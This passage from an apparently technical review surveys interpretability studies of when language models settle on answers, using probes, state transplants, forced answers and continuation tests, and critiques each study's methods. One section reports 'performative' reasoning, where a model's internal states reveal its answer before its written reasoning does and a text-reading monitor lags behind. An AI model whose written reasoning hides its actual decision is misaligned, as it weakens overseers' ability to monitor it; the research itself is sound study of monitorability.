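The 2024 version also includes an intervention in which the early states could influence the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues replaced the upper-layer states near the end of "B = 2 + 4" in the prompt with states from a prompt containing "B = 2 + 3". When the model then wrote its own reasoning, its final answer matched the substituted value in all 2,000 test problems. When they forced it to use the original reasoning, the answer never changed. The early states therefore influenced the answer through the text. However, these states may have carried only the changed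 digit and not the sum, because the replacement included that digit's position.

### Answers that appear at the last step

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks in two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they trained on the tasks. Their method, Tele-Lens, passes a state through a small trained network, then applies the model's own final step to predict the eventual answer. Because the network is nonlinear, it can detect some information that a linear probe would miss. The researchers read states from the first tokens of the reasoning onwards, rather than from the last token of the prompt.

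In the Parity task, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in its reasoning. In the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer an average probability of 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit and 0.97 just after. In Qwen3-32B, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In the Cycle task, the model must decide whether two points in a network lie on the same loop. There too, the answer became readable only when the model had traced a complete path or loop.

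Parity is an extreme case because each further occurrence of the digit reverses the answer, so a partial count is a poor guide to the result. The models' accuracy was also near chance when they had to answer directly, so they cannot do the task without writing out their reasoning. The absence of an early answer is therefore unsurprising, but it is a useful check that the probe does not detect answers that are not there.

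On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe's accuracy rose much earlier. Xu and colleagues regard this early signal as a rough impression rather than the result of planned reasoning. On almost all tasks, the best early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers, which were generally less accurate than its answers with reasoning.

That comparison shows that the early signal is incomplete where the researchers looked, but not that the model lacked an answer. A model that answers directly can use all its layers and every token of the question, while the probe reads only one layer at one token. The model might hold the answer at an earlier token and retrieve it only when needed. The researchers also trained one network per layer to use throughout the text, so each network had to learn every format in which the answer appears, whereas Cox and colleagues could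 fit their probe to a single position.

Other predictions gave a similar result. From a single state, Tele-Lens placed the true token among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but was less accurate for later tokens. Early states predicted the length of the reasoning well on Parity, where it simply follows the length of the input, but poorly on Cycle, where it depends on the path between two points. Xu and colleagues say the models have a myopic horizon, meaning that the models' states mostly support the next few steps.

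Some early signals were nevertheless reliable enough to act on. When the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues stopped the reasoning and asked the model to answer directly. With their stricter threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test and none of the Parity problems. Across all tasks, it skipped its reasoning on 2.8% of questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points.

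### Forecasts that change little with reasoning

Questions about future events are difficult but may not need a long calculation. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model made by Eternis, a company where some of them work. In the main test set, the prompts include news articles and the answers are short free-form phrases. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to make the model answer at once, then compared that answer with the one it usually gives after reasoning.

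The model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from other sources. The answers are not limited to a few options, so this much agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy in that set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

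Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. Their results show that the model can often produce its eventual answer without reasoning, so the answer is usable early, but the reasoning may still reach it independently from the same articles. They also used forced answering here rather than a probe for the answer, so the result doesn't show at which layer the model commits to it. In the main set, a third of the answers given without reasoning differed from those given after it. Some of those differences may be random, which could be checked by measuring how often two separate runs with reasoning agree.

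The immediate answer was more accurate when the model put most of its probability on one candidate. Immediate answers were correct for 54% of questions in the third where the probability was most concentrated, compared with 9% in the third where it was most spread out. Reasoning raised accuracy by two percentage points in the first group and four in the second. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this kind of information to decide when the model should skip its reasoning. Using the classifier reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

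### Why some answers form early

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model can often detect from the words alone that an iPhone does not belong at Iwo Jima, and that is most of what it needs to answer a yes-or-no question. But in the equations above, it has to find B before it can find A. Kudo and colleagues explain the contrast with Cox's earlier work this way. They point out that many of the yes-or-no questions need only factual or common-sense knowledge, and that the probes struggled on Logical Deduction, the task most like their own.

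The scores exaggerate the contrast. With two possible answers, a probe can get a good AUC from partial information, whereas the arithmetic probes had to predict the exact digit. A state that favoured large values of A over small ones would look informative on a yes-or-no question such as "Is A greater than 4?" but might barely raise the accuracy for the digit. A fairer comparison would use yes-or-no questions about the equations and vary only the number of steps.

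Difficulty alone does not explain the late arithmetic answers either. Kudo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problems with an output format that allowed no intermediate steps. The model still solved 77.8% of them, so it could usually do both additions without writing out the steps. In this format, probes read the final answer from the prompt in 40.8% of cases, up from 17.9% when the model wrote out every equation. For the intermediate value, probe accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.1%.

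The equations were of the same kind in both formats, but the model seems to have computed more in advance when it had to answer immediately. When the format called for written steps, the model only had to copy the first equation next, so computing A at that point was of little use. An answer that is missing before the reasoning may therefore be one the model could have produced but did not yet need.

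## Predicting program output: when an answer is readable and when it is usable

If a prompt leaves no room for reasoning, the model has to produce its answer in a single forward pass, so a researcher only has to find the layer at which the answer forms. Chen and colleagues studied this case with prompts that each contain a short Python program followed by an unfinished comment, `# The value of result is "`. The next token should be the digit the program returns. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could typically read the correct digit from the hidden state about ten layers before the model's own remaining layers could turn that state into the digit.

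The programs come in six families, which pass a value along unchanged, do arithmetic, choose a branch, call nested functions, run a loop, or contain the same loops written out line by line. Each family has 4,050 programs, for a total of 24,300. The researchers ran them on 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers. The measurements follow the correct answer, even when the model gives a different one.

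### Reading a state and transplanting it

The researchers trained a separate linear probe at each layer, with eleven classes. Ten are the digits, and the eleventh is for programs with longer answers, so the probe doesn't have to predict a digit when the state contains little sign of one.

In their other measurement, context-stripped decoding, they run the model itself on the unfinished comment without the program. After layer ℓ, they replace the last token's state with the one saved from the same layer when the model ran on the full prompt, then let the remaining layers run. Those layers cannot attend to the program, so any information they produce about its result must come from the inserted state.

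The comment by itself already makes the model favour some digits, above all 1. In a typical run, the most likely digit is about 15 times as probable as the least likely. The researchers therefore subtract the scores that the comment produces without a transplant:

z(ℓ) = z_patched(ℓ) − z_base

Suppose the comment alone gives the digit 1 a score of 4.0 and the digit 5 a score of 1.3, and the transplant raises these scores to 5.0 and 4.5. The digit 1 still has the higher score, but the transplant added 3.2 to the score for 5 and only 1.0 to the score for 1, so the prediction is 5.

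As a check, they left the program in the prompt and blocked the comment's attention to it from a given layer upwards. Accuracy changed with depth much as it did with transplants, with an average correlation of 0.978.

The subtraction can hide a usable answer, though. The model answered 1,460 programs correctly, 13% of all those it got right, even though the probe and the transplant were never both right at the same layer. For these programs, a transplant at the last layer gave the right digit only 28.4% of the time. No layers remain to run after the last one, so before the subtraction the transplant must reproduce the model's own scores exactly. The mismatch has to come from the subtraction or from how the test pools the scores of tokens other than digits. Chen and colleagues suggest that some answers depend on the original code, but that would not explain a mismatch at the last layer. The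 test is probably most likely to miss an answer of 1.

### The gap between readable and usable

For each program, the answer becomes readable at the first layer where the probe is correct, and usable at the first layer where the probe and the transplant are both correct. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between these layers averaged 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. Across all 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth.

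The gap cannot be negative, because an answer counts as usable only if the probe is also correct. When the researchers compared the two measurements separately, the probe was correct no later than the transplant in 74.2% of samples, so the usual order failed in about a quarter of them. The average gap does not show this.

The answers also become readable surprisingly early. For loops, this happened on average 12% of the way through the model, or around layer 3 of 28. A model seems unlikely to have worked through up to four rounds of a loop by then. Some of these early readings must be lucky guesses, since an answer counts as readable after only one correct layer. But luck is not the main explanation, because the average gap between readable and usable stayed at around 10 layers when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row.

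The probes may also have learned some of the calculations themselves, as probably happened in Kudo and colleagues' earlier study of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues kept each program entirely in the training data or the test data. But the generator chooses names at random, so a program in the test data could have the same numbers and operations as one in the training data, with only the names changed. The researchers do not report keeping such programs in the same set. A probe could then predict the answer from a calculation it was trained on before the model had carried it out, which would make the gap look longer than it is.

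### One program, layer by layer

One of the loops starts with a = 3 and b = 4. In each of its four iterations, a takes the value of b, and b takes the old value of a plus 1. The pair becomes (4, 4), then (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6). The program returns a, so the answer is 5.

The study doesn't report the path of a single program, so this example is an illustration based on its averages for loops. At layer 2, the probe predicts 4, a number that appears in the program. At layer 3, it predicts 5, but a state transplanted from that layer still makes the model output a different digit. The answer is readable but not usable until layer 12, where the transplant also gives 5.

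If the later layers preserve this answer, the model writes 5. But if the score for 6, the final value of b, overtakes the score for 5 at layer 22 and stays ahead, the model writes 6, even though the right answer was usable ten layers earlier.

### Answers that become usable and are then lost

When the answer becomes usable, Chen and colleagues call the program Resolved if the model gives that answer and Overprocessed if it gives a different one. When the answer is readable but never usable, they call the program Misresolved if the transplants from the top quarter of the layers clearly favour one digit, and Unresolved if they do not. The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out programs for which the probe was never correct, which make up 0.1% to 5.9% of each family.

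| Program family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loops written out | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

In total, the right answer became usable in 16,045 programs. The model often did not commit to it, and still gave a wrong answer in 6,240 of these programs (39%). These errors account for almost half of its mistakes.

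The exact share is uncertain because an answer counts as usable if it qualifies at a single layer. If the probe is right for ten layers while the transplant produces a random digit at each, the two will agree at least once 65% of the time. Real predictions change less from layer to layer, so the risk of a chance match is smaller but not negligible. When the researchers required three layers in a row, about a quarter of the usable answers no longer qualified, but they report that Overprocessed programs remained common.

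How the model fails on harder programs depends on what makes them harder. As arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four, the Overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%, so the model more often reached the answer and then lost it. As function calls went from one level to three, the Unresolved share rose from 19.1% to 57.4%, so the answer failed to become usable more often.

### Interventions on the lost answers

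To check that the landmark corresponds to a real change, the researchers moved states into a slightly different comment and let the model write any token, without subtracting anything. States taken two to eight layers below the landmark produced the right digit 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the distance and the program family. States from the landmark did so 20% to 44% of the time. Most states still failed with the new wording even at the landmark, so usability seems to be a matter of degree.

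They then tried to recover lost answers. For up to 50 Overprocessed programs per family, they blended the state from the landmark layer ℓ into the state two layers higher:

h′ = 0.7 h(ℓ + 2) + 0.3 h(ℓ)

The model now gave the right answer in 47.8% of cases on average, and less often when the old state was inserted four or six layers higher. The same blend left 60% to 96% of answers correct in programs the model had already solved, so it doesn't improve every answer. Some of the recoveries may come from weakening the later state rather than restoring the earlier answer. A stricter control, blending in a state from a program with a different answer, would help test this.

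They applied the logit lens to 84 Overprocessed programs to find the layer after which the wrong digit stayed ahead of the right one. They found such a layer in 82 programs, and in 65 of these it was one of the last six layers. In those 65 programs, the model's eventual answer was not fixed until near the end of the forward pass.

No single update seems responsible for the wrong digit. Removing the part of the attention update that favoured the wrong digit at that layer recovered 13% of the right answers. Doing the same to the perceptron's update recovered 16%, and removing a random direction recovered none. The balance between the attention and perceptron updates also differs between model families.

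Late layers can also help the right answer. The model solves fewer programs when their loops are written out, although the answer becomes readable at about the same depth. In about 70 pairs where the model got the written-out version wrong, copying in the perceptron outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the matching loop version closed 83% of the difference in the right digit's score but corrected only 13 answers.

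*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports late losses in a simpler task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing among three answers. Letter counts were readable in the early and middle layers, but the perceptrons in the last layers lowered the score of the correct count. However, Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1, so these perceptrons may be pushing the output towards 1 regardless of the word, rather than suppressing the correct count in particular.

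### Why the gap might be a change of format

One explanation for the gap is that the layers in between convert the answer to another format. A probe trained separately at each layer can adapt to that layer's format, but the model's upper layers have fixed weights, so they may be unable to use the answer until an earlier layer has re-encoded it.

But the answer might also keep the same format and grow stronger. A faint signal can be enough for a probe to read but too weak to outweigh the other digits in the output. Or the early probes might detect the numbers in the program, and the model might compute the answer only later.

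The interventions leave unclear how well later layers can use the earlier format. When Chen and colleagues replaced the later state entirely with the one from the landmark layer, instead of blending the two, they recovered only 10.4% of lost answers. Rescaling the landmark state to the length of the later one raised recovery to 31.5%, so much of the mismatch between the states was in size rather than direction. They also blended the first readable state of Unresolved programs into the fourth layer from the top. The model then answered 22% to 38% of these programs correctly, which suggests that its last layers can use some of what the early states contain.

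Testing each layer's probe on the other layers would provide more direct evidence, and the study already has the probes for it. A probe trained on layer 5 should work at least as well at layer 20 if the answer keeps its format and grows stronger, provided the noise does not grow too, but it should fail there if the format changes.

A failed transfer could also mean that the early probe had detected something other than the answer. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ensure that no calculation appears in both the training and the test data, as Kudo and colleagues did in their later study. They should also group programs by the layer at which the answer becomes usable, so that averaging does not blur a sudden change. Chen and colleagues do not report transfer between layers, so a change of format remains a hypothesis.

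### The form of the response comes first

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which responses are valid and which one to choose. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to track both in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. In the first half of the layers, the valid options (A to D, for example) rose to the top of the predictions. In the second half, the top letter kept changing on a general knowledge test. On a test of whether a text is positive or negative, the lens predictions favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. A valid option that ranks first halfway through the model may therefore be only a default.

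The researchers also replaced the state in a general knowledge question with the state from the same layer of a sentiment question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at a low layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a high layer. In three of the models, this switch happened near the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top predictions.

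This intervention shows when the model fixes the form of its response, but not when it selects a letter. Testing that would require swapping states between two questions with different correct letters. The lens also detects an answer only as a prediction of the next token. A model might encode Paris as the answer before it identifies Paris as option C, and a probe trained to detect the answer itself might find it earlier than the lens does.

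### When a method finds no answer

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) argues that standard methods miss some commitments entirely. He studied how two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, complete rhyming verses. He reports that Gemma commits to a rhyme early and no later layer corrects it, while in Llama rhyme words appear at some layers but fade before the output. He first tried six methods to change Gemma's rhyme, including steering and replacing the whole state, but none made the target word the model's top choice.

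He succeeded with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's activity into features, some of which correspond to single words. In one verse, he suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and added the feature for "around". At the last token of the prompt, this raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.457, but it had no visible effect at any earlier token.

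Jacopin concludes that planning is invisible to the other six methods, but his appendix suggests simpler reasons for their failure. He judged them by whether the target became the most likely word, but judged the transcoder method by how much the target's probability rose. The six methods also left the competing rhyme in place. Four of them also injected transcoder features, so their failures do not show that the residual stream lacks the plan. The logit lens, which reads the residual stream, showed rhyme words from layer 14 of Gemma's 26 layers to the output.

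The evidence that the commitment is early and irreversible is also limited. The "around" feature enters at layer 22, at the token just before the rhyme word. Jacopin could not overturn the commitment by adding a feature for "back" in the last three layers, but he does not report whether that injection works when there is no commitment to overcome. In a separate test of factual recall in Llama, replacing the states of the subject's tokens in the last four layers no longer changed the answer, but this may only mean that the model had already copied the information to other tokens.

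Probes can read information from a model's internal state even when changing that state has little effect on the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the state there with one from a verse with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they relied on the rhyme word in the first line. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in small models. Probes could partly read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing this information did not make the models' predictions worse.

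The six failures in Jacopin's study were failed interventions, not failed probes, so they give little direct evidence of what a probe would miss. But a negative probe result also depends on the method. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the count even though probes could barely read the count from them. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examines syntax in language models. Steering along a probe's direction did not change the output at any strength tested, but replacing whole states did.

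A linear probe that performs at chance shows only that this probe cannot decode the answer from that layer and token. The answer is more likely to be absent if the same kind of probe succeeds at a later layer, and if replacing the whole state at the earlier layer with the state from another run does not transfer that run's answer.

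## Long reasoning traces: when the answer stops changing

The models in the program study had to find an answer in a single forward pass. Developers train reasoning models to think at length before replying, so these models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the answer could change at any of them. Several groups have tried to find the point in the reasoning after which the answer stops changing. Their estimates range from the first tenth of the reasoning to its end, partly because the groups used different tasks and partly because they defined the point differently.

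### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, from the first part of the models' reasoning. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a general knowledge test, and its questions mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

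The researchers made each prediction in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states up to a given point. They also used forced answering at that point, recording the probability the model gave to each option. And they asked a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and judge which option the first model would choose. They told this monitor not to solve the question itself and allowed it to reply "N/A".

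On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's internal states already reveal its answer but its text does not.

Their measure of performativity compares how quickly the two kinds of prediction improve over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.90, the gains would be 0.20 and 0.60, and the measure would be the difference, 0.40.

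| Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| R1, forced answers and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answers and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the two tests is huge for R1, but for GPT-OSS the value on MMLU-Redux is only about twice as high.

A value near zero shows that the two curves rise at the same rate, but they can still be far apart. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the measure would be zero even though the text left out much of what the probe could detect. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers did stay ahead of the monitor. The monitor was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe always names an option, so some of the gap on MMLU-Redux may come from this difference.

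The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1. Probes predicted the model's answer at the start of the trace more accurately for larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy began near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the trace. Small models may have to work out answers that large models recall from memory. But the comparison is rough, because the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. In the two largest, the probes also failed in most layers, possibly because of problems in training them.

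### Single tokens and pooled tokens

The probes in these experiments were not the simple linear probes described earlier. Boppana and colleagues tried those first, and they stayed close to chance. The probes that worked were attention probes, which combine the states of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, an attention probe gives option k the score

Σₜ a(t) v(k)·h(t), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σₛ exp(q·h(s))

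The vector q determines how much weight a(t) each token gets, and v(k) measures how strongly that token's state indicates option k. Training sets both vectors, and they stay the same at every point in the text.

For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions in the text. The best linear probe reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.2%, which is about chance.

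The researchers conclude that the model updates its internal state at particular tokens and does not keep its answer at every token. If a linear probe read the answer perfectly at 5% of tokens and guessed at the rest with 28% accuracy, its overall accuracy would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.28, or about 32%. The result is therefore what we would expect if one token in twenty held the answer in a common format.

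The near-chance score would also fit a dynamic code, in which every token might hold the answer in a format that depends on what the model is writing at the time. A single linear probe could not learn all those formats. The score is good evidence against one stable code that all tokens share, but it doesn't show whether the answer is missing from most tokens or keeps changing format. Cox and colleagues' linear probes may have worked because they had only one position to learn, the last token of the prompt.

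The attention probe's success is ambiguous too. The probe can use the question's tokens, and its accuracy was already above chance while the model was still reading them. If one of those tokens holds the answer, the probe can keep reading it there for the rest of the trace. A steady prediction at step 40 may then depend on a state the model computed before step 1. The model can also attend to that token, so the answer remains available to it, but the steady prediction doesn't show that the newer states contain the answer. A researcher could test whether they do by applying temporal generalization along the text, with token positions in place of moments.

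Attention probes could read the answer from layers 20 to 60 in R1, with a sharp improvement around layer 20, and from roughly the upper two thirds of the layers in GPT-OSS. But Boppana and colleagues scored each probe only at its own layer, which gives only the diagonal of a cross-depth matrix. These results therefore don't test whether the models encode the answer the same way across layers.

Testing attention probes across layers would need an extra control. A probe moved from layer 30 to layer 50 could fail because v(k) no longer points towards the answer, or because q no longer gives the most weight to the right tokens. Only the first failure would mean the answer had changed format. A researcher could separate the two by using the token weights from layer 50's own probe and transferring only v(k) from layer 30.

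### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which looks like a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor flag moments when a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 flagged moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

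The paper's abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Reconsidering was about half as common when the probe was confident throughout, so a good deal of it happened with no sign of internal doubt.

The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's leading probability moved by 20 points. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the sizes chosen for the window and the shift. A written change of mind is therefore a poor guide to when the decodable answer changes.

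### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, define the moment of commitment using forced answers alone. They made a model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence p(i) in the answer it gave after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

p(i) − p(i − 1)

If confidence starts at 0.10 and then goes to 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence jumps by 0.70.

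Every trace has a largest jump, even when confidence rises smoothly, so the definition is informative only if that jump stands out. It did in GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The definition also doesn't require the answer after the jump to be the final one, but when the researchers checked GPT-OSS 20B on problems from AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, stopping at the boundary gave the final answer in every trace they kept.

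They also studied Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, and added logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond to the two mathematics sets. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. The model family mattered more than the task, which seems to conflict with the sharp contrast between easy and hard questions in R1.

The choice of traces probably explains much of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model gave a wrong answer without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. This leaves out most of the questions a model can answer from memory, which produced the strongest effect in R1. It also means the boundaries cannot show how often a model has its answer before it starts to reason.

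### What the text after the boundary does

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it leaves the final answer unchanged. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of cases for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

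So the later text matters less, but corrupting half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the correct earlier text when the researchers corrupted the later text, whereas they removed everything after the boundary when they corrupted the earlier text.

An answer can also depend on a process without depending on every step in it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Preventing the final version of the model from attending to a sentence that used a carried digit disrupted the answer no more than hiding a random sentence did. Also hiding the preceding sentence, where the model had usually worked out the carry, disrupted the answer clearly more than hiding a random pair did. A researcher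 who removed only one sentence at a time could therefore conclude that neither was needed.

The words in the text do not mark the boundary either. Scalena and colleagues found that sentence openings such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before. This is a weaker link to the model's internal state than in R1, where the moments flagged by Boppana and colleagues' monitor were half as common in confident traces. However, Scalena and colleagues counted opening words, while the monitor looked for genuine changes in the direction of the reasoning.

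### Detecting the boundary at different depths

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect whether the model had no answer yet, a provisional answer or its final one. The probes do not identify the answer itself. They were tested at four depths and with different amounts of preceding text. The table shows how often, on MATH-500, a probe first signalled a final answer at or after the boundary, rather than before it or never.

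| Model and window size | Halfway up | 80% | 90% | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 64 | 91% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma, 128 | 89% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemma, 256 | 83% | 88% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen, 64 | 81% | 92% | 95% | 81% |
| Qwen, 256 | 89% | 82% | 78% | 72% |

The paper reports that deeper layers carry more information about the boundary, and its best probe for each model is at or near the top layer. But this advantage depends on the window length, and with the longest window in the table, Qwen's detection rate falls steadily with depth. The safer conclusion is that a probe halfway through the model can already distinguish a provisional answer from a final one.

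The probes also locate the boundary less precisely than these rates suggest, because a late signal still counts as a detection. On MATH-500, they fired at exactly the right sentence in 27% of traces for GPT-OSS, 15% for Gemma and 4% for Qwen. Gemma's detection rate is 62% in the paper's main results but 95% in the comparison of settings, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Probes trained only on MATH-500 also worked on the other three sets, with detection rates between 69% and 99%, so they must have learned something more general than the content of the MATH-500 problems. This could be an internal sign of commitment or a trace of what the model has just written, such as a completed calculation. Each probe was again scored only at the layer it was trained on.

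### Recoverable answers

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, let the model finish its reasoning freely. They cut traces at every tenth of their length and sampled eight continuations from each cut. For models in thinking mode, they count an answer as recoverable from the first cut where at least six of the eight continuations are correct. By this kind of rule, 52% to 88% of reasoning tokens came after the answer was recoverable, across five model configurations and tests of mathematics, science and programming.

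Forced answers from the same cuts were correct much less often. After 10% of the trace, Qwen3-32B's answer was recoverable on 70% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, but forcing produced the right answer on only 34%. On one problem, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached the correct answer of −50, while the forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu say that forcing failed on 42% of recoverable cases, but the 208 failures they count are 42% of all 500 problems and about 60% of the recoverable ones.

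A free continuation gives the model time to work out the answer, which explains the gap more simply than Wang and Zhu's description of the model as knowing the answer before it can say it. Continuations from the 10% mark were about 5% longer than the reasoning that remained in the original trace, so the model was not skipping any work. The first tenth of the trace also contributed little. On problems the model could solve, continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote over eight fresh attempts. Replacing 30% of the tokens in that first tenth with random ones lowered the continuations' success by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu take this small drop as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but we would also expect it if the model barely needed those tokens.

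They also prove that the forcing prompt shifts the model's distribution of answers by at least the size of the gap. If the right answer has a probability of 0.80 when the model continues freely and 0.35 when forced, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.45. This is true by definition, whatever causes the gap, so we can't use it to tell whether forcing suppresses an answer the model already has or stops the model before it has one.

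The 52% to 88% figure is therefore best understood as the share of reasoning written after the model was likely to succeed. An answer can be recoverable in this sense when the model has only read a problem it can solve.

### Preference between two answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out an extreme version of this problem. If a model always picks its most likely next token, restarting it anywhere in its own text reproduces the rest of that text. A continuation test would then find that every answer was fixed from the first token. Their alternative is to calculate how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other at each token. For a yes-or-no question, the preference is

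δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each P is the probability the model would give to the wording of that answer if it came next. A δ of 2 means that yes gets 88% of the probability the two answers share. The model counts as committed from the first token at which it prefers its eventual answer with a δ of at least 2 in size, provided that the preference never switches before the answer appears.

They tested Qwen3-4B on short problems with a fixed output format. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, its verdict appeared after 41 to 54 tokens on average, and its preference had settled 17 to 20 tokens earlier. When it had to compare two sums, the verdict came at about token 37 and the preference settled 31 tokens before that, almost as soon as the model began to write. In a replication with stricter formats, the preference settled fewer tokens before the verdict.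 On the comparison task, the last preference matched the verdict in every case, including the 16% where the verdict was wrong, so the measure follows the model's own answer whether or not it is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted δ from the state of the latest token alone, at layer 21 of 36. Within each output format, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. This is much better than the near-chance result for single tokens in R1, probably because a fixed format of about 50 tokens leaves few kinds of position for a linear probe to learn. When they trained the probe on the other formats and tested it on a reworded prompt with new line labels, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. Training on all the formats together worked well. The states for different prompts therefore share information about the answer, but not in one fixed direction. Zhang and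 colleagues tested every layer with its own probe and did not report transfer between layers.

Steering could shift δ slightly but rarely changed the verdict. Dalton found something similar for carried digits in addition. Linear probes could read the carried digits, but replacing the model's states with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 tests.

### One trace, several moments

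An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a model reasons for ten steps about a question to which the right answer is yes, and a forced answer after each step gives these probabilities of yes:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

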